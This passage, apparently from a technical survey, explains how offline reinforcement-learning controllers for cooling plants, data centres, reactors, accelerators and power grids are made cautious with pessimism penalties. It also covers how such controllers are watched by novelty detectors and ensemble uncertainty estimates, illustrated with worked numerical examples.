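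Model-based methods estimate the error one step earlier, in a simulator made of neural networks fitted to the log. The best known, *MOPO* (2020), lowers the reward for steps about which the simulator is unsure:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\max_{i}\left\|\Sigma_i(s,a)\right\|_F$$

Each network $i$ outputs a predicted spread $\Sigma_i$ along with its prediction, and the largest spread in the ensemble sets the penalty. The original formula deliberately includes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so a policy trained with it will avoid some actions that the log covers well but whose outcomes are random. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead describes such penalties as measuring disagreement within the ensemble, which would be epistemic uncertainty alone.

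*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) gives the guarantee behind MOPO as

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a)-\gamma\left|G(s,a)\right|\right]$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true return, the expectation is over the learned simulator, and $G$ is the error in estimated future reward that the simulator's wrong predictions cause. Nobody can compute $G$ without the real plant. MOPO replaces it with the spread, so the guarantee holds only where the spread is at least as large as the error.

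In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026), a benchmark built from records of the DIII-D fusion device, model-based methods did best on average, but no method was best on every task. The benchmark's test environment is also fitted to such records, so it has the same kind of gaps.

### Pessimism in a simulated reactor

Chan and colleagues measured how much pessimism a controller needs. Their value function is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns an estimate $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ that grows with distance from the data. It estimates the reward from taking one action and then following the plant's historical practice. Every 30 minutes, the controller chooses the action that maximizes $\mu-\kappa\sigma$, minus a small penalty for changing the settings, where a larger $\kappa$ means more pessimism. Training never takes a maximum over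 unlogged actions, so inflated values cannot spread to the estimates for earlier states, but the controller can still pick an action whose value is overestimated.

With $\kappa=0$, 13 of 15 simulated start-ups failed, and with $\kappa=3$ none did. The value functions explained about 98% of the variation in five logged start-ups held back from training, and their 95% intervals contained 94% of the held-back results. Those tests did not reveal the 13 failures, because the held-back runs contained the same narrow range of actions as the rest of the log.

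For a single action, $\kappa=3$ means a 99.87% probability that the true value is above the score, if the Gaussian process is well calibrated. Chan and colleagues caution that this guarantee does not extend to the controller as a whole, which compares several hundred actions at each step and picks the one with the highest score. This is the same selection effect as in the example.

### DeepThermal

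DeepThermal, the coal-plant system that Su and colleagues described, learns from a simulator fitted to operating records. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) reduced the records to 100–170 state variables and 30–50 actions, leaving 1 to 2 million steps at intervals of 20 to 30 seconds. Two checks limit how far training relies on the simulator.

The first adds small random noise to the input and discards a simulated step if the prediction changes too much. A prediction can pass this check and still be wrong. In the earlier cooling example, the network's straight line has the same slope at load 120 as at load 80, so noise would change the output equally at both. The second check estimates how densely the log covers the state and action, and reduces the reward where this density $p$ is below a threshold $l$:

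$$\hat r\ \leftarrow\ \frac{\hat r}{1+\kappa\,\max(0,\ l-p)}$$

With $\kappa=5$, the value that Zhan and colleagues used on standard benchmarks, a density 0.2 below the threshold halves the reward.

In six tests at two power stations, combustion efficiency peaked at 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a percent would save a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. However, the tests compared each unit only with its own condition before the test, so part of the gain could have come from other changes.

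DeepThermal displayed recommended boiler settings, and operators carried them out. Recommendations that differed greatly from the current setting appeared in red, which meant the operator should adjust the setting. The color did not account for how much data supported the recommendation, so in an unfamiliar state, a badly wrong recommendation would look especially urgent.

### Cooling two server rooms

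In 2025, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues gave a learned controller direct control of the cooling equipment in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China, each with 10 or 11 air-cooling units. The controller set each unit's fan speed and water valve every five minutes. It had about 180,000 logged samples to learn from for one room and 140,000 for the other, far fewer than the million that researchers often use for simple benchmark tasks. The logs also had narrow coverage because conventional controllers had produced them.

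The training rule combines value with two restraints:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{log}}\left[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\left(\pi(s)-a\right)^2-\ell(s,\pi(s))\right]$$

The squared term keeps the policy's action close to the logged one. The last term, $\ell$, uses two learned models of the room, one that predicts forwards in time and one that predicts backwards. It penalizes an action if the backward model fails to undo the step that the forward model predicts. Zhan and colleagues added it because a policy constrained only to stay close to the log generalized poorly from so little data.

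The data centre's operator first let the controller run four cooling units per room, then six, then all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the units used 14 to 21% less energy per unit of server energy than under PID control, and the cold aisles stayed below their 25°C limit. The largest savings come from comparing runs in October and November with a baseline from May, although shorter before-and-after tests in the autumn also showed a clear drop. The controller responded well when the load on one server rack fell and rose sharply, but this is a much milder test than a heatwave with a chiller out of service.

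Zhan and colleagues could not try rival methods on a live data centre, so they built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They ran each method for six hours at each of three loads, with a stricter limit of 22°C. CQL saved energy but performed poorly on temperature violations, while the new controller had no violations. CQL is designed to be pessimistic about the total reward, which trades energy against temperature, and a low estimate of that total does not keep the temperature under a limit.

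### The cost of caution

Pessimism can also rule out good actions. In the example, suppose one unlogged action is truly worth 20, twice as much as any other. With three times the error subtracted, its estimate would have to exceed 24.1 to beat the best logged action, which happens only about 21% of the time. One or another of the 100 ordinary unlogged actions is chosen by luck at least as often.

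*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the offline methods of the time, when trained on data from a single policy, failed to outperform that policy, so an operator would have gained nothing by installing them. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report a version of CQL that reduces excessive pessimism by learning from several logged steps at a time and performs at least as well as the policy that produced the data.

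The right amount of caution depends on the data. In DeepThermal's benchmark tests, looser thresholds worked better when the log was varied and the simulator accurate, and stricter ones worked better otherwise. In the data-centre study, giving more weight to value and less to closeness to the logged data saved more energy, up to a point. Chan and colleagues' main controller earned a median return of 13,464 at $\kappa=3$, compared with an average of 10,414 in the logs, so its caution still allowed a large improvement. A second version, with a different assumption about how smoothly values change, also needed $\kappa$ of at least 3 to stay near the logged data once the reactor had settled, but it then held the temperature 2 K from its target.

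### When the state itself is new

All of these methods compare actions within a state, and they help little when the state itself is unfamiliar. The cooling plant's records never combine a hot afternoon with a chiller out of service. When the two coincide, every action is unlogged and, in the example's terms, has an error of 5. Subtracting three times the error lowers every score by 15, so the ranking does not change and the controller still chooses the most overrated action.

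Far from the data, Chan and colleagues' controller would instead hold its last action. Its Gaussian process returns nearly the same estimate and uncertainty for every action there, so only the penalty for changing the settings still distinguishes them. Its $\sigma$ would rise from a typical value of about 4 to about 480, but this controller would also give operators no warning unless engineers had connected $\sigma$ to an alarm.

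Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training never uses values for unlogged states, but that the finished policy may encounter such states in use. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that policies for a simulated running robot tended to enter unlogged states of extremely low value when trained with CQL or with the closeness rule that the data-centre controller builds on.

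Their remedy adds random noise to logged states during training and teaches the policy to steer back towards good logged states. This made the policy more robust to disturbances in simulation. But it can only help when some action leads back to familiar conditions. It can't help when a chiller fails, because no fan speed or valve position will return the chiller to service. In that case, the operator needs a monitor that checks the state itself.

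## Detecting states unlike the training data

A novelty detector scores how much current conditions differ from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers can fit both the score and the threshold to records of ordinary operation. Most detectors run alongside the controller and do not require changes to it.

### States, sequences and transitions

The simplest detectors compare each state separately with the training data and score how unfamiliar it is. If a junction's training data include no queue longer than 20 cars, a queue of 60 gets a high score immediately. But early in an evacuation, a queue of eight cars no longer clears in one green light. These detectors miss the change because a queue of eight is ordinary in the training data.

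A sequence detector scores the last several states together, so it can flag a queue that stays at eight for many cycles. It can still miss a fault that the controller compensates for. If a valve in a cooling plant sticks half shut, the controller might raise its pump command from 100 to 125 to keep the flow at 100. Flow and temperature would then stay normal, and a detector that receives only those measurements would miss the fault.

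A transition detector also receives the command and checks whether the plant responds as it did in training. In training, a command of 125 produced a flow of 125, so the detector would catch the valve fault. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that such a detector can miss an unfamiliar state if the system still responds normally. For example, a queue three times longer than any in training still shrinks by the usual number of cars per green light. The next queue equals the present one plus arrivals minus departures. Neural networks can often extend linear relations like this one correctly, so the prediction may stay accurate while the signal controller is far outside its training data.

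Mittag and colleagues added a second score for how unusual the combination of state and action is, and found no clear benefit. However, their tests altered sensors, actions or the system's response, and none was designed to put a normally responding system in an unfamiliar state.

### Distance that allows for correlation

The usual tool for scoring several readings jointly is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state is from the average of the training data, allowing for how the readings vary together:

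$$d^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the list of current readings, $\mu$ is their average in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which gives how much each reading varies and how strongly each pair varies together.

Take two readings from a cooling plant, the outdoor temperature and the amount of cooling delivered. Standardise each one, so that 0 is its average and 1 is one standard deviation above. The plant delivers more cooling on hot days, so suppose the correlation $\rho$ is 0.9. For two standardised readings the formula becomes

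$$d^2=\frac{x_1^2-2\rho x_1x_2+x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

On a normal hot afternoon both readings might be 1.5, which gives

$$d^2=\frac{2.25-4.05+2.25}{0.19}\approx2.4$$

If a chiller is out of service on an equally hot afternoon, the cooling delivered might be −1.5:

$$d^2=\frac{2.25+4.05+2.25}{0.19}=45$$

If the training data follow a normal distribution, only 1% of ordinary pairs of readings have a squared distance above 9.2, so the second afternoon's is far above that threshold. An alarm on either reading alone would stay off, because each reading is at least 1.5 standard deviations from its average about 13% of the time.

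On a plain graph, the two afternoons are equally far from the average, at a squared distance of 4.5. The training data vary widely along the line where both readings rise together, with a variance of 1.9, but very little across it, with a variance of 0.1. Dividing 4.5 by each variance gives 2.4 for the afternoon on the line and 45 for the one off it.

A 1% threshold also causes regular false alarms. A controller that acts every five minutes produces 288 scores a day, so about three would exceed the threshold on an ordinary day.

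Assuming that the training states follow a normal distribution can fail badly. If a plant runs at a load of about 40 at night and 80 by day, the average is 60, so a load of 60 has a distance of zero even though the plant may never have run at that load. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem by fitting a separate normal distribution to the states in which the controller chose each action, then measuring the distance to the nearest distribution. For training data that contain faulty readings, it also fits the average and covariance to the most tightly grouped part of the data.

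Their detector, which they tested on Atari games, measures distances between values inside the controller's neural network instead of between raw readings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this approach has errors no threshold can remove, because an unfamiliar input can produce ordinary internal values. For example, if every chiller was in service throughout training, the chiller-status reading never changed, so the network could not learn to use it. Its internal values may then barely change when a chiller fails.

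### Switching controllers in a particle accelerator

An alarm can also trigger an automatic switch to another controller. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, designed such a switch for a simulated particle accelerator. A learned controller sets the strength of 22 magnets that keep the beam narrow. The fallback is extremum seeking, which makes small changes to the magnets and moves toward settings that improve the measured beam. It needs no model of the accelerator and can adapt as the equipment drifts, but with 22 magnets to adjust it can be slow and may settle on a mediocre solution. To save time, it starts from the settings the learned controller recommends.

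Each beam profile contains 16,000 numbers, so a full covariance matrix would have about 128 million distinct entries. Saxena and Scheinker instead trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each profile into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. They trained it on 680,000 of the 700,000 profiles they generated. Three numbers per profile were enough, but with two, the reconstructions were poor and the compressed values were far from normally distributed.

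The switch uses the squared distance of the compressed profile from the centre of the training data:

$$\text{controller}=\begin{cases}\text{learned} & \text{if } d^2\le\tau\\ \text{extremum seeking} & \text{if } d^2>\tau\end{cases}$$

To test the distance, they moved one magnet along the beamline by up to a metre, a change absent from the learned controller's training. They compared 128 profiles from this drift with 8,192 familiar ones. Most familiar profiles had distances of about 2 to 4, while those from the largest displacements reached about 5 to 6. The autoencoder received no information about the magnet's position, so the change was detectable from the beam measurements alone.

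How well these ranges separate depends on whether the plotted values are distances or squared distances, which is unclear from the paper. Under the assumed normal distribution, almost no familiar profile should exceed 5 if the values are plain distances, but about 17% should if they are squared. In that case, a switch set at 5 would often replace the learned controller needlessly.

The study also gives no error rates or value for the threshold $\tau$, and it leaves tests of the complete switching system to future work. It therefore shows that the distance rises with one kind of drift, but not that the switch would act before the beam hit the pipe wall. The familiar profiles came from random changes around one expert-tuned setting, so the detector may also flag some states that the learned controller was trained on.

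### Predicting the next state

Haider and colleagues built a transition detector from five neural networks that learn how the system responds to actions. Given the current state and action, each network outputs a probability distribution for the next state. The detector draws 200 predictions from each network and compares all 1,000 with the observed next state. The score is the smallest error, so it is high only if none of the predictions came close. Ordinary randomness in the system should rarely raise the score, because the predictions are spread out to allow for it.

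They tested the detector on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen step after a change scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary step. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For large changes, such as extra force on a robot's arm, the AUC averaged between 0.85 and 0.96, depending on the task. For changes of about 1%, it was between 0.47 and 0.58, but those changes reduced the controller's reward by at most 1%.

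In two of the tasks, several single-state detectors did worse than guessing on the small changes. At the start of each run, the robot moved briefly to a stable position and then stayed there. This movement made up little of the training data, so the detectors scored it as more unusual than the disturbance. A cooling plant's morning start-up could cause the same problem.

Haider and colleagues set the alarm threshold using five ordinary runs held out of training. The highest error in those runs worked reasonably well for three tasks. In the fourth, the runs were at least five times as long and had more isolated peaks, so the highest error was too high a threshold. The problem would be worse for an engineer using a year of plant records.

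A transition detector can score an action only after the outcome is known, so its alarm comes too late to stop the command that triggered it, though it can prevent the next wrong one.

### Patterns over time

Some faults change each reading only slightly but in the same direction for many steps. Dirt on a camera lens, for example, causes similar errors in successive readings. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues simulated this in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by adding random noise and then, partway through a run, making each error depend on earlier ones. Haider and colleagues' detector did little better than guessing, with average AUCs of 0.51 to 0.59 across three groups of tests.

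Their own detector, DEXTER, scores the last ten states together as one window. For each measured variable, it calculates hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks and how closely each value follows the one before. An isolation forest then repeatedly splits the training data at random values and gives a high score to any window that can be separated from the rest in only a few splits. DEXTER averages these scores over the variables. In the simplest test, its AUC was 0.89 when each error depended on the previous one and 0.83 when each error depended on the one two steps earlier.

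A second version adds up small excesses over time, using a method called CUSUM:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+A_t-\bar A\right)$$

$A_t$ is the current score and $\bar A$ is its average in ordinary operation. Suppose ordinary scores vary between 0.3 and 0.5 and average 0.40. If a fault raises the average to 0.45, every score may still fall within that range, but the sum grows by about 0.05 per step and passes a threshold of 1 after about 20 steps.

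Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary runs would cause a false alarm. Their runs lasted about 200 steps. A cooling plant runs for months, and random variation would eventually push the sum over the threshold, so an engineer would need to subtract a small allowance at each step or reset the sum regularly.

DEXTER was worse at finding sudden, severe changes. When strong random disturbances affected the actions in the pole-balancing task, its AUC was 0.55, compared with 0.98 for the transition detector. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both detectors. Oddly, DEXTER usually scored better on the minor version of a change than on the severe one, and its need for a ten-step window does not fully explain this. This may be because some detectors' scores rise during any run, whether or not anything has changed. Mittag and colleagues found that this rise can inflate benchmark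 results.

DEXTER's forests also score each variable separately, so they would miss the hot afternoon with little cooling if each reading followed an ordinary course. Averaging the scores also weakens the signal from a fault that affects only one variable. With 50 variables, the average changes by a fiftieth as much as that variable's score. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) replaced the hundreds of statistics with two, the window's average and how similar its latest reading is to the others. They report slightly better accuracy with about 600 times less computation, but their detector still treats each variable separately.

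### A guarantee and its assumptions

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) aim to detect both states that training rarely covered and changes in how the system responds. They train five autoencoders to compress and then reconstruct the next state, given the current state. Each should reconstruct common transitions well and rare ones badly. They then run the controller again in its training environment, sort the reconstruction errors, and use them to set the detection threshold. They claim that the detector will catch a chosen share, $1-\delta$, of out-of-distribution transitions.

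If $\delta$ is 0.05 and there are 1,000 sorted errors from ordinary operation, the threshold is the 50th smallest. The alarm sounds when all five autoencoders' errors reach this threshold, but 95% of the ordinary errors also reach it. About 95% of ordinary transitions would therefore cause an alarm if the five errors were always equal, and about 77% ($0.95^5$) would if they were independent. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate also produces a high rate of false alarms, and say that using several autoencoders reduces that rate.

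The guarantee assumes that the set of ordinary errors is large and representative. Because the threshold comes entirely from ordinary transitions, the guarantee must also assume that at least 95% of unfamiliar transitions produce errors above the threshold in all five autoencoders. The ordinary data cannot establish this, and a state that is new but easy to reconstruct could break the guarantee.

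Guarantees of this kind normally also require *exchangeable* data, meaning data whose statistical properties would not change if they were shuffled. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) point out in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* that successive inputs to a physical system are correlated in time and do not meet this condition. For example, ten thousand readings from one week in May contain little information about conditions in August.

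A more common approach is to set the threshold near the top of the ordinary errors. If the threshold is the 950th smallest error, and the same assumptions about ordinary data hold, about 5% of ordinary transitions would have errors above it for any one autoencoder. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of unfamiliar transitions.

In four simulated tasks, Prashant and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.94 for rarely visited states and 0.73 to 0.81 for changed systems. AUC combines results across all thresholds, so these figures do not show whether the detector achieved its guaranteed rate at any particular threshold.

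### Novelty is not failure

A controller can act correctly in an unusual state. Guérin and colleagues argue that the ideal monitor would flag exactly those inputs on which the model is wrong. A detector that only compares inputs with training data cannot do this, because its score doesn't depend on which controller is running. If two traffic signal controllers were trained on the same traffic data, the detector would raise the same alarm for both during an evacuation, even if only one handled it well.

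Such a detector may stop a controller that is still working adequately. In Haider and colleagues' pole-balancing task, the detector identified large disturbances with an AUC of 0.96, but those disturbances reduced the controller's reward by only 2%. On I-24, a strict detector fitted to the speed-limit controllers' simulated training data might have raised an alarm nearly all the time, even though there was no obvious harm.

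A detector may also raise no alarm when a controller errs in a familiar state. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that engineers tuned for the best overall score but that never learned to recognise one traffic sign. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) combined a novelty detector for robots with a second detector that looked for failures. The pair worked better than either alone, probably because the failure detector could catch subtle changes at critical moments that the novelty detector missed.

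Some detectors try to ignore unfamiliar inputs that are harmless. Cai and Koutsoukos weight each part of the input according to how much it influences the model's output, so an unusual reading that the model does not use counts for less. In the cooling plant, this could cause the detector to miss a chiller failure. If the controller learned to ignore the chiller-status reading because it never changed in training, the detector would ignore it too. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) instead looks for several unfamiliar observations in a row, together with high uncertainty about the action, because a robot can often recover from a brief anomaly.

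The main argument for novelty detection is that it needs no examples of failure. A detector trained to predict failures directly needs many, but a well-run plant has few in its records, and operators would not deliberately cause failures to collect more. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* uses only a few successful runs for training and calibration, and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) also sets its alarm thresholds from successful runs. A failure detector is usually a learned model as well, so it may miss kinds of failure that were absent from its own training data.

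Novelty detection can also stop a controller before anyone knows whether its action would be harmful. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on the fallback controller. In the Chinese data centre described earlier, a false alarm would return the cooling units to PID control, which kept the rooms cool but used more energy. In a wildfire evacuation, the fallback might be the junction's weekday timing plan, which suits one-way traffic no better than the learned controller does. An alarm there would help only if it brought in a police officer or a timing plan made for evacuations.

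## Estimating the controller's own uncertainty

Engineers can judge whether a particular controller is likely to be wrong by estimating how uncertain its outputs are, instead of comparing states with the training data. Most methods obtain several outputs for the same state and measure how much they differ.

### Several answers to one question

Several answers usually come from a *deep ensemble*, a set of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Training pushes every network towards the same answer where data are plentiful, but their answers may differ where there are no data.

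Suppose each of $M$ networks predicts the delay that a green light will cause, as an average $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, give the standard way to split the total variance:

$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

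Here $\mu$ is the average of the $\mu_m$. Two invented cases with five networks show why the split matters.

| Situation | Predicted averages | Predicted standard deviation | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with erratic arrivals | 19, 20, 20, 20, 21 | 11 | 121 | 0.4 | 121.4 |
| Evacuation | 5, 15, 20, 25, 35 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 125 |

The totals are almost equal, but only the evacuation calls for an alarm.

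An ensemble can consist of policies or value estimates. Policies can disagree harmlessly when two choices of green light are equally good, because one policy may learn to prefer the first and another the second. When value networks all estimate the future reward of one fixed policy, there is a single correct answer, so their disagreement is better evidence of missing data.

Training many networks takes a lot of computation. *Monte Carlo dropout* instead gets several answers from one network by repeating the calculation with different units randomly switched off. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, points out that these answers all come from variations on one solution, whereas separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions.

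A value network can also predict a distribution of future rewards instead of an average. A wide distribution means that future rewards depend heavily on chance, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. In an unfamiliar state, the predicted distribution is an extrapolation and may be narrow and wrong, so a single network of this kind cannot replace an ensemble.

### When every network is wrong

In the earlier cooling example, a network trained on loads up to 80 extended a straight line and sent too little water at load 120. Suppose five such networks have final slopes between 1.5 and 1.6. At load 120 they output 124, 125, 126, 127 and 128, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The plant needs 144, so the average is 18 too low, an error about 13 times the apparent uncertainty. The networks give similar outputs because their shared design extrapolates in a straight line.

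*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) also warns that, in engineering models, highly correlated networks produce narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. According to *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the belief that networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs rests largely on small demonstrations with few input variables. In its tests on large image classifiers, disagreement was a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs. It may work better for the many infrastructure controllers that have few input variables, but the cooling example has only one.

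Vieira and colleagues trained graph networks to estimate speeds across a road network from readings at some of its points, and scored them on a measure that penalises both inaccuracy and misplaced confidence (lower is better). An ensemble of five scored 2.39, barely better than a single network's 2.51. A baseline that predicted the same average and spread everywhere scored 1.37. The ensemble's speed estimates were more accurate than the baseline's, so overconfidence explains its worse score. A Gaussian process scored 0.98, and its uncertainty rose with distance from the training points, as it should.

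Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement to how graph networks blend information from neighbouring points, which makes their estimates change smoothly across the network. All five fit the training points, and because their estimates are smooth, they can differ only slightly between those points. The paper proves a limit on disagreement under these two conditions. Graph networks also performed best on unseen outages in de Jong and colleagues' grid tests, so a design that makes a controller more robust could make disagreement within its ensemble a less useful warning. Nobody has shown this for a grid controller, though, and the proof covers predictions, not control.

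Larger networks tend to disagree less too. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, trained image classifiers of increasing size and found that the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%. Part of the fall comes from the arithmetic of small ensembles. If five networks each assign nearly all their probability to the same answer, the smallest clear disagreement is one of the five choosing a different answer. Smaller disagreements come from a network splitting its probability between answers, and the usual formula for classifiers counts most of that uncertainty as aleatoric. Adding networks reduces this effect. The larger classifiers were still better at detecting unfamiliar images, so a falling epistemic share does not by itself make an alarm ineffective.

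### Three alarms for a video-streaming controller

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compares a policy ensemble, a value ensemble and a novelty detector on the same learned controller, Pensieve, which chooses one of six bitrates for each roughly four-second piece of a streamed video. Playback stalls if the bitrate is too high for the connection, and the picture is needlessly poor if it is too low. A video's score is the sum of its pieces' bitrates, minus a penalty for the time spent stalled and minus the size of every change in bitrate between consecutive pieces.

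When an alarm sounded, control passed to Buffer-Based, a simple rule that chooses the bitrate from the amount of video already downloaded. The researchers used six datasets of connection speeds: 3G records from Norway, 4G records from Belgium, and four artificial sets drawn from two gamma distributions, a logistic distribution and an exponential distribution. They trained Pensieve on each and tested it on all six over an emulated network, which gave six matched pairs of training and test datasets and 30 mismatched ones. The mismatches vary in severity. For instance, one gamma distribution has the same shape as the exponential one but twice the average speed.

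Pensieve beat the simple rule on all six matched pairs but usually lost to it on mismatched ones. It lost nine of ten mismatched tests for the two training sets with detailed scores in the paper, and in some tests it did worse than choosing bitrates at random.

The novelty detector was a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the training data. It received the average and standard deviation of the ten latest speed readings, collected over five steps for the real datasets and 30 for the artificial ones. The system switched after three flags in a row, which kept it from reacting to one odd reading but delayed the alarm.

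Each ensemble had five networks. At every step, the program discarded the two outputs furthest from the average and measured the disagreement among the other three. It switched when the variance of this disagreement over the last five steps stayed above a threshold. This method could miss a problem because the program might discard the only two outputs that differ from the rest, and because disagreement that is large but steady has almost no variance.

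An alarm that sounds more readily will catch more failures, so a fair comparison has to hold constant how much performance each alarm loses in familiar conditions. Rotman and colleagues first fixed the novelty detector's settings, then adjusted each ensemble's threshold until all three versions scored the same on the training distribution. That score was above the simple rule's but below Pensieve's, because all three alarms sometimes switched away from Pensieve needlessly. Any difference on mismatched data then reflects how well each signal works for the same loss.

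The researchers rescaled the scores so that random choice gets 0 and the simple rule gets 1. Over the 30 mismatched pairs, all three alarms improved on plain Pensieve's worst, mean and median scores. The novelty detector had the best worst case and the best mean. The value ensemble had the best maximum, probably because it let Pensieve continue in unfamiliar conditions that it could handle. The policy ensemble's mean was below 0, worse than random choice, and its worst case was far below the others'. But its median was slightly better than the other two, so a few very bad pairs must account for its low mean.

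Rotman and colleagues conjecture that separately trained policies learn different but equally good ways to stream video, and so disagree even on training data. Calibration then sets the alarm threshold high enough to tolerate this disagreement, so the alarm misses real problems. The value networks avoid this because they all evaluate the same policy. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it separately.

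The experiment suits novelty detection unusually well because the datasets differ in connection speed, which the detector measures directly. The detector also trained in under eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each policy and four for each value network. But the study covers only one controller in emulation, and a stuck valve or a hidden queue would not show up so directly in a detector's inputs.

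Later work on streaming has also tried checking each action directly. In *SafeSABR* (2026), a program predicts a satellite link's capacity and lowers any bitrate request that would drain the video buffer too far. This check can work when the controller is confidently wrong, but it depends on the capacity forecast.

### Handing a distribution network to an optimiser

Zhang's study, published in September 2026, applies an ensemble of value networks to a simulated power distribution grid. Its main test uses a low-voltage grid with 907 buses, where the controller sets 102 generators, 13 batteries, 10 capacitor banks and a transformer. Each value network predicts a probability distribution of future reward, including penalties for breaking voltage and line limits. Running each network several times with dropout produces $B$ distributions $P_1,\dots,P_B$ for the same state and action.

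Zhang defines the two kinds of uncertainty as

$$\text{epistemic}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}W_2(P_b,P_\star)^2,\qquad \text{aleatoric}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\operatorname{Var}(P_b)$$

where $W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance and $P_\star$ is the central distribution, found by averaging the others quantile by quantile. Suppose two normal distributions both have standard deviation 2, with averages of 10 and 14. The central one has an average of 12, and both uncertainties equal 4. If instead both averages are 12 but the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the epistemic uncertainty is 1 and the aleatoric is 5. The measure therefore also registers disagreement about risk, which a comparison of averages would miss. To stop the networks from converging on the same answer, training rewards them for differing in their average predictions.

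Zhang sets the threshold by running the controller and a reference optimal policy on simulated stress events kept out of training, such as load surges and sudden losses of solar power. States where the controller does much worse than the reference count as critical, and the threshold is a low quantile of the epistemic scores in those states. With a tolerated miss rate of 10% and 200 critical states, it would be roughly the 20th smallest score. This limits missed failures among the simulated events, but it doesn't limit false alarms or guarantee that the controller's uncertainty will reveal kinds of failure that nobody simulated.

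When the score reaches the threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over. It uses a physical model of the network to find the cheapest settings for the current step within the limits. Google's cooling controller has a related rule that filters out low-confidence actions.

The epistemic score from 11 value networks separated unfamiliar from familiar conditions with an AUC of 0.986. With five networks the AUC was 0.979, and a standard density-based novelty detector reached 0.977. The ensemble therefore detects unfamiliar conditions only slightly better than the density-based detector, despite needing more computation.

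The epistemic score's advantage is in ranking unfamiliar episodes by the amount of damage. Across these episodes, its rank correlation was 0.61 with lost reward and 0.46 with extra constraint cost, where 1 means that two orderings match exactly and 0 means no relation. For four novelty detectors, the correlations were −0.22 to −0.16 with lost reward and 0.04 to 0.11 with constraint cost, so they barely separated harmful unfamiliar conditions from harmless ones.

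With a miss rate of 10%, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost in critical states. With a miss rate of 20%, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88.0%. If the optimiser removed all the excess wherever it ran, handing it a random 61.5% of episodes would remove about 61.5% of the excess on average. Choosing episodes by the epistemic score therefore removed roughly 26 percentage points more than random choice would at the 20% miss rate, and roughly 18 more at the 10% rate.

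Even if the optimiser makes most of the decisions, Zhang argues for keeping the learned controller because it is faster in familiar conditions. Ordinary days would presumably need fewer switches. But an offline optimiser that Zhang used as a reference never broke a limit in the main test, so the case for the learned controller depends on how much time it would save a real operator.

### Conformal prediction

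Ensemble scores have no common scale, so Zhang had to set a separate threshold for each trained ensemble. *Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to produce a range that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability.

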